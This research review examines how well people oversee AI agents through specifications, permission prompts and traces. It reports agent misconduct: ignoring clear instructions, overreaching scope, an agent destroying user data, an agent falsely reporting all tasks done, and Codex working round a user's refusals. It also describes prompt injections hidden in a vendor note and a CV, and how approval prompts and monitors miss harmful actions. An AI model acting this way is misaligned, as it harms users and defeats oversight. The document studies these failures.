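A better specification can fill a gap in a request, but it can't do much when the agent ignores a clear instruction. Agents asked for confirmation after developers had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval developers had required. One developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration.

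Tang and colleagues attributed 15.36% of all the episodes to an unclear or incomplete request and 36.49% to a failure to follow a clear instruction. They couldn't determine the cause of another 26.85%. These figures are rough, since GPT-5.4 matched the experts' final judgement of the cause only 72% of the time. The 15.36% may also understate the harm done by gaps in requests, because a user easily notices when an agent breaks a rule they have just typed but may never find out that it guessed at something they forgot to mention.

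Inaccurate self-reports also make it harder to work by trial and error. One developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature was finished, and it replied that all ten tasks were done. The developer then tried the feature and got an error about a missing database column. People who trust such a report without testing the software will miss the mistake. Over the period studied, breakdowns became less frequent per user message, but broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them.

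In 90.50% of breakdowns, the only harm to the user was extra effort and lost trust. Eleven breakdowns caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent changed a login system's cloud settings and destroyed existing users' data.

Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 1,504 episodes (9.33%). They class the rest as unknown rather than unresolved, because people who get what they wanted often move on without saying so. In 91.49% of the visible resolutions, the agent fixed the problem only after the user explicitly corrected it. The user took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The 91.49% figure is partly a result of the method, because mistakes that an agent catches before the user complains usually don't appear in the data.

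### What happens to constraints in writing

Some written limits work well. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot experiment by Qu and colleagues in which Claude Code never went beyond the request when the prompt ended with a statement of what was authorised and what was out of scope. When the researchers removed only that statement, Claude Code overreached in 17.1% of runs.

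Agents did worse on ANCHOR, a benchmark with longer lists of constraints that Abdo and Brom also cite. Its constraints cover matters such as scope, the order of work and how to report it. The best system obeyed 70.1% of the individual constraints but satisfied the whole list in only 19.0% of tasks. The two tests used different tasks and systems, so they don't show that length caused the difference. Still, every rule in a specification is another the agent can break, so a planner who adds twenty should expect to check for violations.

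### Does it help to write well?

If gaps in requests cause failures, people who express themselves clearly should get better software. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) tested this with 100 university students in Zurich. The students built small web apps by prompting Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and never saw the code. In one task they copied a sample app, and in another they added features to an existing app. The third task used a toy program whose labels gave no clue to its purpose, so students couldn't just name a familiar type of app, such as "a meal planner". The students also wrote an essay explaining a technical concept to non-experts and took tests of computer science and general reasoning.

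Students' computer science achievement correlated with their vibe coding scores at *r* = 0.39 and their writing skill at *r* = 0.29, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Controlling for general reasoning lowered these correlations to 0.28 and 0.19, and the writing correlation was no longer statistically significant. Computer science achievement and writing skill together accounted for about 21% of the variation in vibe coding scores.

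Better prompts seem to explain part of the link between writing and success at vibe coding. An expert who hadn't seen the finished apps graded the prompts, and the grades correlated with vibe coding scores at 0.48. Prompt quality statistically accounted for about half of that link. The reason computer science helped people who couldn't see any code is less clear. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that it may teach people to break a problem into parts, or give them vocabulary for describing what a program should do. But their study is correlational, so it can't show that a course in either subject would make someone better at vibe coding.

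Unlike the music teacher, every student in the sample had also taken an introductory computer science course. The students were describing a working app that they could click through as often as they liked, whereas the teacher has to decide what she wants as well as describe it. The study is good evidence that describing software is a skill, but it provides little evidence about whether people know what to describe.

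### When the agent asks

An agent could also ask the user for missing details. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a model to shorten 500 real software issues so that they lacked important details. Another model, with access to the full issue, played the user. When the prompt required agents to ask questions, their performance improved by up to 74% over working from the short version alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue.

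The agents almost never asked questions unless prompted to. When the instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 still failed to ask in 44% of the cases where it needed to. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the instructions encouraged it. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) got better results by using a separate agent to spot missing information. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, this setup solved 69.40% of the shortened issues, compared with 61.20% for a single agent.

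The gaps in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) are harder to spot. In each of 300 software and database tasks, annotators removed, made vague or contradicted several details that an agent couldn't guess or look up. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". With all the details supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to work out what to ask, it solved 39.3%. On the software tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

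This benchmark probably makes not asking look more harmful than it is in everyday work, because an agent fails a task if it misses a single gap, and many real gaps have several acceptable answers. More important for planners, Claude found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could see only the request. An interview held before the agent has looked at anything will therefore miss many gaps.

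Waiting has drawbacks too. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this in more than 6,000 runs on three benchmarks, removing one detail from a task and supplying it at a chosen point in the agent's work. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts on the benchmark where timing mattered most. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know what to deliver, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data to use.

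| When the agent got the detail | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An answer about the goal was almost as useful after 10% of the work as at the start, but had lost most of its value by 30%. Answers about inputs lost value more slowly. Supplying a missing constraint could help even later. On a benchmark of code repairs, agents that received the constraint after 90% of the work still succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% without it. These percentages come from small groups, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

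Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, about halfway through, which is much too late for a question about the goal.

An agent has to explore before it can find many of the gaps, but it has to ask about the goal before it has built much. Plan mode allows a sensible compromise, in which the agent explores without changing anything and then asks. Claude Sonnet 4 did roughly this in the tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues. It read the code first and then asked around four questions, which got it nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder got from six when the prompt made questions compulsory.

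These experiments make a good case that agents should ask more, and earlier, but they don't test whether real users have an answer to give, which is what the two sides disagree about. The simulated users in *Ambig-SWE* and *HiL-Bench* were given the missing details, and Gulati and colleagues supplied the correct answer themselves. A real teacher who is asked to choose between a weekly calendar and a list of free times may not know, or may choose the calendar and regret it a week later.

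Where the teacher has no answer, the agent could make the choice and point it out afterwards. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second model can find such choices in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*. In one test, they deleted requirements from a project's documentation and had the model look for behaviour in the code that the documentation no longer covered. Organising the code and documents into a graph of related behaviours improved the results for most of the eight models. A tool like this could tell the teacher that the agent had chosen a weekly calendar, so she would know she could reconsider it.

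### Specifications compared with plain prompting

No published controlled experiment seems to have compared writing a specification first with plain prompting on the same work. The best evidence on how people use specifications comes from Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for working from specifications, and analysed Reddit discussions and 266 active code repositories. Practitioners reported that agents behaved more reliably with a specification but that planning and review took more effort. They used specifications selectively, mainly for new features.

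Agarwal and colleagues found little earlier evidence apart from the tool makers' own claims. It included a study of four projects, a course with 14 students, and evaluations of two systems by their own developers. A much larger study covered 88,052 proposed code changes but looked for signs such as a linked issue or structured requirements in the description, not for specification files.

They also suggest that individuals may benefit mainly from clarifying what they want before they delegate. If so, answering an agent's questions for half an hour might help the teacher as much as writing three formal documents. Teams have another reason to write things down, since colleagues can't review what one person typed into a chat.

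Several other studies come close to the missing comparison. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) reports 128 trials on 32 features, but it compares specification-first work with and without extra checks against the existing code. The checks raised model-judged quality by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a user study in which programmers do one task with Claude Code's planning workflow and another with an assistant organised around design decisions, so neither task uses plain prompting. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026) is a plan for a study in which people write a specification, then tests, then code.

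Abdo and Brom designed a strict specification-first workflow and still thought of new requests after work had started. The user has to approve each document before the next stage can start, and each task lists the files the agent may change. Abdo and Brom report on nine features in seven of their own projects, with no comparison group, and they finished all the planned tasks for five of the features. A check after each batch of tasks flagged undeclared changes 11 times out of 247, and most of these came from the computing environment or from requests that Abdo and Brom made during the work.

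*Ambig-SWE* compared detailed and vague requests in a controlled experiment, and agents did better with the detailed ones. But somebody had already investigated each problem and written it up, and the experiment didn't count that effort. Defenders of plain prompting say its main advantage is that a person can try the result and ask for changes, which the experiment also didn't allow.

### A trial that could settle it

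A fair trial would need people who want software for themselves, so that no researcher has already decided what the right result is. They would be split into three groups. In the first two, an interviewer would ask each person about twenty choices in their app before they see any software, and record how sure they are of each answer. The first group would then approve a written specification before the agent starts, while the second would begin with a one-paragraph prompt and refine the app as they went. The third group would go straight to prompting, because the interview might itself help people clarify what they want. Everyone would get the same agent and the same number of hours, including time spent on writing and review.

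After a month of use, the people interviewed would answer the twenty questions again. Testers who didn't know which group an app came from would look for silent defects.

If people's answers stayed much the same, and the specification group had fewer defects and was at least as satisfied, that would be strong evidence for planning first. If people reversed many answers they had been sure of, and both prompting groups ended up with apps that suited them better and worked just as well, that would support starting with a rough version. The results may well differ by kind of choice, with refund rules staying the same and page layouts changing. The trial should therefore report the two separately, because an average could hide that planning first works better for one and starting with a rough version works better for the other.

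## Do people stop harmful actions when asked to approve them?

An agent can disobey its specification, so a permission prompt is often the last chance to stop a bad action. In the largest experiment on this, most people let a dangerous command through, and Anthropic relied on that result when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In a smaller study of everyday errands, people who approved each action stopped more than half of the agent's overreach. The participants in the two studies were doing quite different jobs, so the results contradict each other less than they seem to.

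### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

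The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other figures in this table are calculated from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

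Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have been only slightly safer than using the classifier alone, because the testers caught few of the dangers it missed. They stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

Testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the 5% may partly reflect differences between testers who got through 50 prompts and those who didn't. The low early rate seems more important than the decline, because about five in six testers approved the command before they had much time to get tired. Shorter sessions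 or regular breaks would therefore have fixed only a small part of the problem.

The experiment probably understates how careful people are, because testers in someone else's test environment have little to lose and may reasonably assume that nothing there can be damaged. Auto mode's test may also have been easy, since the commands were clearly dangerous. In Anthropic's March test on 52 real cases of overreach, which were often ambiguous, it missed 17%. The experiment's headline figures also leave out false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, the gap between people and auto mode is 75 percentage points, and people guarding their own work would have to be far more careful than these testers to close it.

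### Approval rates in everyday use

Anthropic's usage data support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% Anthropic reported in March. About 62% of users have turned on the mode that skips nearly all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

A high approval rate can't show that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a user answers 1,000 requests, five of which are dangerous, and refuses 30. The approval rate is 97% whether those 30 include all five dangerous requests or none.

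Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to a command. But users often reject a plan just because they want a better one, so the 39% rate doesn't measure how many plans were dangerous.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. The most common reason for stepping in, selected by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

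Developers who review an agent's code closely don't necessarily review its actions closely. Of the developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code the developer later reads.

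Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts. Developers who inspected diffs were somewhat more careful with several risky types of action, including destructive commands.

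### How developers say they decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default, though people could give more than one answer. Some check only the name of the file or the command.

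About 77% of them also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all said they are more willing to grant read-only access. If people consistently followed these rules, far more than one in seven of Anthropic's testers should have noticed a clearly dangerous command. Developers probably overrate their own vigilance, and the testers probably cared less than they would have at work.

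The interviews help explain how the rules of thumb fail. One person worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent. Salerno and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference. A product that learns from past clicks could stop asking for approval because a tired user had clicked "approve" fifty times.

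One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. If the music teacher refuses to let an agent read the file that holds her payment key, she probably means that it shouldn't get the key by any route, but a "deny" button applies to only one command. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

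### Comparing harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. In May and June 2026, it took sessions from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, choosing ones its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database would score 7 for severity.

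Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%, and manual approval had the higher share at every severity level.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on which sessions get flagged. Suppose six in every 10,000 sessions cause serious harm in both modes, and the safety systems flag all six. If they also flag 94 harmless manual sessions but 244 harmless auto mode sessions, harmful sessions make up 6% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, although the modes are equally safe. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published percentages aren't enough to rule it out.

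Users also chose their own mode, and auto mode was still opt-in for most of them, so those who chose it may have been doing different work. The comparison gives no sign that auto mode made serious harm more common, but it is only weak evidence that switching a given user to auto mode would cut harm by more than half.

### A simulated day with an assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people in the United States who, like the music teacher, didn't work in the software industry. Each participant supervised a scripted assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary to do what the participant had asked, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The actions didn't affect anyone's real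 money or data.

Yan compared three ways of handling permission. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let some actions run and passed the others to the participant. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

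| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for differences between the actions, written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most of the necessary actions in all three groups.

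The model in the second group couldn't block actions itself. On this short script, it passed all seven overreach actions to the participant, along with three of the 11 necessary ones, so every overreach action that went ahead did so because a person clicked "allow". If the model had blocked those ten actions, as auto mode would, it would have stopped all of the overreach but also the three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

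Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, though, because Yan counted any action the assigned task didn't call for as overreach, even if the person welcomed it. In the group asked to approve each action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, while only seven let it announce their trip in public. Excluding the airport call, that group blocked about 68% of the overreach.

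### Why the written rules blocked so little

Yan's participants mostly used standing rules to postpone decisions, although such rules should help most when they settle a question before anyone is busy or tired. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

The group faced 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these, and the "automatically" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered permission prompts, and people approved 133 of them.

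Choosing "ask" for spending makes sense, because "never" would have stopped the assistant from booking the $35 ride people wanted. Every action involving private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing they wanted, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for that category. They didn't know in advance what the assistant would try, and "ask" looks like the cautious choice.

It is less clear why people who had written rules then approved so many of the prompts. Part of the reason could be that those who felt strongly had chosen "never" and so saw no prompts. But that can't be the whole reason, because across the whole group the assistant read private messages for 19 of 35 people (54%), compared with 12 of 34 (35%) in the group that approved each action. Perhaps setting some rules made people feel that the important protection was already in place. Yan didn't collect participants'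 reasons, so this is a guess.

Participants reported a similar sense of control in all three groups, so a firm that chose a permission system by this measure alone could have picked the one that blocked least.

Participants took only about 11 minutes on average to complete the study, including questionnaires. Yan also added people to the written-rules group after the initial random assignment had ended, though the result was much the same without them. Because the four categories were very broad, the study is better evidence against coarse rules set in advance than against user-written rules in general.

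### One in seven, or three in five?

When people had to approve each action, they stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment and 59.6% of the overreach in Yan's. Neither study tested why the two results differ, so the explanations here are inference.

Bad actions were far more common in Yan's study than in Anthropic's test. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach, so anyone paying attention would soon have learned to expect more. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts, and by the time it appeared, they had plenty of evidence that "allow" was the right answer.

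Participants in the two studies also understood their task differently. Yan told participants that their job was "to make decisions as it acts, like supervising a new assistant". Before starting, they answered eight questions, including one on whether an assistant should read private messages it hadn't been asked to touch. Anthropic's testers thought they were in a coding study, and nobody told them that permission prompts mattered.

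*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. The researchers gave 303 people ordinary tasks to do with an agent that an attacker had turned against them. In one task, choosing the best job candidate, a note hidden in a CV biased the agent's recommendation. The researchers avoided hinting at a security test, and only 8.6% of participants noticed anything wrong. This figure is much closer to Anthropic's result than to Yan's, though it isn't directly comparable with either because noticing a deception is harder than refusing a request.

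Technical skill probably doesn't explain the difference, because the people without software backgrounds did better. Li and colleagues found that technical experts were more easily deceived in some scenarios, apparently because the experts trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output.

The wording of the requests may matter more. Yan's participants read plain sentences such as "Read your private messages". According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products consist of a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative form. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports about agents and files. In 31 of them, an approval prompt gave the user too little information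 to decide. Another 80 involved automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

Everyday use of a coding agent is more like Anthropic's experiment, because dangerous requests are rare, the prompts are technical, and the user is thinking about something else. The main difference is that the files belong to the user, so a real user would probably catch more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. It would still be unwise to count on anything near 60%.

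### An invoice that looked harmless

If wording matters, a better approval prompt might help people review actions better. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports a test of this with 80 volunteers and gives an example that would fool most careful people.

A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing hidden instructions, follows them, and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name is unremarkable. To spot the violation, someone has to know that the file contains the raw rows and remember that the user said to send only totals.

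Each volunteer used one of four screens. The first showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also let volunteers read the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth showed the same facts as the third but stated their combined effect directly above the buttons: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It didn't label the action a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare it with "summary totals only".

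Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, for 960 in total.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

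Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Going from the log to the combined effect reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this estimate is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved seven of 30 harmful requests on each screen.

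The better screens also take longer. Fifty prompts at 33 seconds each would take nearly half an hour, compared with under 14 minutes for the short descriptions, and a user facing hundreds a day would probably stop reading. Half of the requests in the test were harmful, but the paper warns that habit may become the main danger when violations are rare. So these screens seem best suited to the few decisions left after a sandbox and automated review have handled the rest.

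The system that tracks where each file came from can also block actions without asking anyone. In a separate test with scripted attacks on two small models, it cut the share of runs in which one agent took a forbidden action from 43.3% to 5.0%, while the number of harmless tasks that agent completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. When the original restriction is as clear as "summary totals only", software may be able to detect a violation without a person.

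### Making a rule when the request arrives

Yan's participants had to write their rules before seeing any requests. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested ConLeash, a system that instead offers a rule when the agent asks for approval. If an agent wants to email a brochure, the user can choose which files it may attach and who it may send them to from then on. A later attempt to send something else to a stranger would trigger a new prompt.

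Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and a conventional prompt with "allow", "deny" and "always allow" buttons. They chose a limited form of "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% for the conventional prompt's "always allow", which covered every future use of the tool. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash. It let 41.9% of tool calls run without a prompt because they fell within limits the user had already set.

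Before the study, only three of the 16 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" to make prompts go away. This suggests an answer to the puzzle in Yan's results, that people may avoid firm rules because the ones they are offered are too broad, and commit more readily when they see a concrete case. The music teacher might hesitate over "may the agent send refunds?" but agree to "refund up to £30 to the card that paid, for a lesson cancelled at least a day ahead".

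The study is small, though, and its main results are about which buttons people chose and what they liked. Someone who doesn't read the prompt can also choose the wrong limit, and that mistake applies to every later request the limit covers.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, containing 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously allowed. Auto mode stopped six of them and ConLeash detected 278. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, which auto mode approved as an ordinary file operation. The comparison favours ConLeash, because many of the 291 actions were probably harmless and they match the boundaries it was built to track. But the result shows how much the 89% in Anthropic's experiment depends on the commands being clearly dangerous. Auto mode mainly checks for actions that are risky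 in themselves, while a user may also care about an ordinary action in the wrong place.

### A field trial with planted commands

A convincing trial would be independent of companies that sell agents and would follow people doing their own work for months. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the quality of oversight can be measured while people work. Anthropic's method of changing only the text of a prompt makes this safe, because the software would insert dangerous requests but never carry them out.

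Suppose 400 developers take part for six months, or about 120 working days, and their agents each propose 50 actions a day that would normally need approval. Planting one dangerous request in every 500 would give each developer about 12, and the whole trial about 4,800. Researchers would randomly assign developers to one of four systems:

- permission prompts that show the raw command
- permission prompts that show the consequence and the user's original instruction
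- automated review that blocks actions
- automated review that passes doubtful actions to the user

Two further changes would test the explanations for the gap between Anthropic's and Yan's results. A random quarter of each group would get planted requests ten times as often. Everyone would consent to the researchers altering some requests, but only half would get a weekly reminder to look out for them. A parallel group of non-programmers could use an assistant for email, bookings and payments.

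An outside panel would decide beforehand which planted requests count as dangerous, and would include ambiguous ones like "clean up old branches" as well as obvious ones. The researchers would also count the harmless actions each system stopped, the time people spent on prompts, and any real damage. Afterwards, participants would say which approved actions they had wanted, so that a call to the airport that someone wanted wouldn't count as a failure.

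If developers protecting their own work missed most of the rare harmful requests despite the clearer prompts, there would be little reason to keep asking them about routine actions. If the clearer prompts helped them catch most of the ambiguous requests that automated review allowed, companies should rewrite their prompts and keep people involved in those decisions. If people did well only when planted requests were frequent or reminders continued, employers that rely on human approval would have to keep testing their reviewers.

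## Do traces and summaries show what the agent did?

A permission prompt covers one action before it runs. To find out what an agent did over a whole afternoon, the music teacher has to rely on the trace and any summary the agent writes at the end. Designers who focus on the overseer's attention hope that better traces and summaries would help her understand a run she didn't watch. Sceptics suspect that much of this understanding is illusory, because a tidy list of steps looks like evidence and someone who scrolls through it may trust the result more without checking anything.

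Legibility is how well an interface lets a person understand what an agent did and why. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to improve it in three studies with Microsoft's prototype Magentic-UI. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The researchers partly agreed with the sceptics, concluding that listing and summarising an agent's steps can create "an illusion of accountability".

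### Errors that people missed

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could change the plan, step in or try again, so the results measure how well the person and the agent did together. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 |
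| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The one failure in the pizza task came from a participant who had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The trace listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The participant could have caught the error by checking the cart, but not by reading the trace more carefully.

Six times in the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them went on to get the right answer.

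Other problems came from choices nobody had made explicitly. The aquarium's prices vary by day, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted the calculation to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two people found out, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

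The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these errors a better trace would have prevented.

### Three kinds of summary

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then made three shorter displays by hand and asked people to judge whether the answers from finished runs were correct. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation summary was a short text that justified the answer, with links to screenshots. The specification summary was a checklist of requirements for the answer, followed by the agent's assumptions. People could also open the full trace.

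| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Each display had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only six judgements out of 23.

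People's written explanations of their decisions are probably more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one thought they could have followed a similar process themselves. A flowchart makes this mistake easier because each box describes a sensible step, while the fault is in how the agent carried it out. Others were reassured by seeing screenshots for every criterion they could think of.

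The specification summary could show that the agent had failed to find something, which one participant thought the flowchart and citation summary were "entirely unable" to do. But participants found it hard to relate the specification's checklist to the order of events. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary.

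On average, people liked the full trace least of the four displays, but those asked which would best help them check an answer ranked it first.

### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the last study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot, and an icon marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this design and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

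The results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

When people correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new design and 271 with the ordinary trace (*g* = −0.65). Across all answers, they saved only about 12 seconds (*g* = −0.29). Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (*g* = 0.18). Judging from the published averages, people spotted 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, and the whole gain in accuracy came from accepting two correct answers that they had rejected with the ordinary trace.

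People's confidence changed more. They rated it from 1 to 7:

| What the person did | Ordinary trace | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were much less sure of themselves than people who accepted a correct one. With the new design, that difference disappeared because confidence in accepted wrong answers rose by more than a point (*g* = 0.85). Losing this doubt seems harmful even though accuracy did not change, because doubt gives people a reason to look again or ask somebody.

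The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers made the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a tick. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

Twelve people are too few to settle whether effects of this size are real, though they are enough to reveal how users go wrong and might have revealed a dramatic improvement. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new design could have made people moderately worse at the task or much better. The interval for faster error-finding includes zero, and the interval for misplaced confidence starts just above it, at 0.01. The misplaced-confidence result is based on 11 missed errors per design, some of which probably came from the same people.

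Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have made the results for the two designs more similar. Few people would go to that trouble for an everyday errand.

### The step a summary leaves out

The studies show that a full trace contains the detail a person needs to find an error but is too long to read. In the 100 real coding sessions that Sun and colleagues used to test monitors, traces averaged about 54,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), roughly the length of a short novel. The longest had more than 326,000.

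A summary short enough to read can leave out the step that went wrong. "Found the ticket prices" could mean that the agent copied the prices from the official page or that it guessed them. "Tested refunds" could mean that it tried all five of the music teacher's rules or only cancelled one lesson a week ahead.

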